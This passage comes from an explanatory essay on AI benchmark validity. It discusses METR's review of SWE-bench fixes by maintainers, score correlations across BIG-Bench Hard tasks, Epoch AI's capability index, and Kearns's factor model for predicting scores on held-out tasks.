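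The size of the gap is less certain than that standard error suggests, because METR's margins don't include the uncertainty in the acceptance rate for human fixes. That rate, 68% on 47 fixes, has a standard error of about seven points. If the true rate were 55%, the model in the example would score 62%, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. The gap is very unlikely to disappear, though, since it is 35 points without any adjustment.

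Reviewers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had passed work that failed at what SWE-bench is meant to measure. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those faults make a model less useful, but a test of whether a model can fix problems might reasonably ignore them. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models, so moving from automated tests to human review can affect some models more than others.

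METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, METR told the maintainers not to reject a fix for lacking its own tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show how current models would do. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

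### Scores that rise together

Despite the failures above, success on a benchmark often carries over. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as one would expect if the benchmarks measured something real.

Psychologists use the same kind of evidence for tests of people. A theory of reasoning ability, for example, predicts that people who reason well will also do well on certain other tests. The theory's predictions about how abilities and tests relate form a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes how researchers can validate a test by checking whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests as the network predicts.

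Kearns provides some of the best data on this for language models, using scores from 4,395 models whose weights anyone can download. The scores cover 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning questions. The rank correlation between scores on two tasks averaged 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up facts in a list of objects.

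These correlations can be converted into the chance that the better of two models on one task is also better on another. If scores follow a bell curve, that chance is about 73% for a correlation of 0.64, 89% for 0.93 and 54% for 0.11. A score on one task is therefore a useful guide to performance on a typical other task, but a poor guide to performance on an unusual one.

### Capability indices

If scores share a common cause, researchers can combine many of them into an estimate of it. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number for ability. A simple version of the formula is

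score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then still share a scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took.

With α = 1, models with abilities of 2 and 4 would score 88% and 98% on a benchmark of difficulty 0. On a benchmark of difficulty 3, they would score 27% and 73%. So if two tests measure the same ability, scores should fall sharply on the harder one while the models stay in the same order. The results for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro fit this pattern, so the lower scores on Pro don't by themselves show that Verified measured the wrong thing.

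A single score also hides differences between models' strengths. On *Humanity's First Exam*, models almost always got logical deduction right, which was where people were least accurate, but struggled to count objects, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the accuracy of people and models correlated at −0.64. The exam used questions that some model had failed, so this may not hold for questions in general. Still, anyone who assumes that a model with an excellent logic score can also count the mugs in a picture is relying on a pattern found in people.

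### One ability or several?

Kearns applied a standard statistical method to the 19 tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Other researchers have called a similar factor "artificial general ability", after the general factor that psychologists find in people's test scores. Kearns argues that the factor mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better on almost everything.

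This is only partly convincing. Model size explained just 47% or so of the variation in the factor, and after Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48. If larger models score higher because training gave them more ability, size is a cause of that ability rather than a rival explanation for the scores.

Kearns proposes a model that keeps size, ability and measurement error apart:

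1. It corrects each score for guessing and converts it to a scale with no upper limit, since a gain from 98% to 99% may reflect more improvement than one from 50% to 51%.
2. It treats each ability as w · log(n) + ε, where n is the number of parameters, w is how much the ability grows with size, and ε is whatever else makes one model better than another of the same size.
3. It treats each converted score as a weighted mixture of five abilities, plus an error specific to that task.

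Three main abilities then replaced the dominant factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the first to counting and simple formulas, the second to reasoning and common sense, and the third to keeping track of many steps.

Kearns says the general factor disappeared because size was included, but most of the change seems to come from converting the scores. A version that used the converted scores and left size out found almost the same three abilities, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Whether language models appear to have one general ability or several may therefore depend on how researchers choose to measure improvement near the top of a test.

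### Predicting an unseen test

It is better to judge these models by their predictions than by the names given to abilities. Kearns set aside one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the set-aside task to estimate how those abilities relate to it, and predicted the highest 20% from that relationship. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions on the converted scale, where lower is better.

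| Prediction based on | All 19 tasks | Without the hardest task to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Other scores, combined by a standard method | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Other scores, combined by Kearns's model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

A model's scores on the other tasks predicted its score on the missing task much better than its size did, which is good evidence that benchmark scores have something in common that model size doesn't explain. The advantage of Kearns's model over the standard method is not statistically significant, and it nearly disappears without the task of working out when someone was free to go somewhere.

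Results on individual questions may predict a model's performance better than its total score does, as they did in earlier work cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. Two models with the same total may have failed quite different questions, and those failures can show which model will struggle on a new task.

However, Kearns predicts scores only across similar tasks. All 19 use multiple-choice questions from one collection, and the method needs most models' scores on a task before it can predict the rest. This is closer to Recht and colleagues' test on new photographs than to predicting whether a maintainer would accept a model's code. METR's study includes maintainers' decisions, but it covers only five models, too few to show how well a benchmark score predicts those decisions. A larger study could have maintainers review fixes from several dozen models, then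 check whether a capability index predicts their decisions better than the SWE-bench score does.
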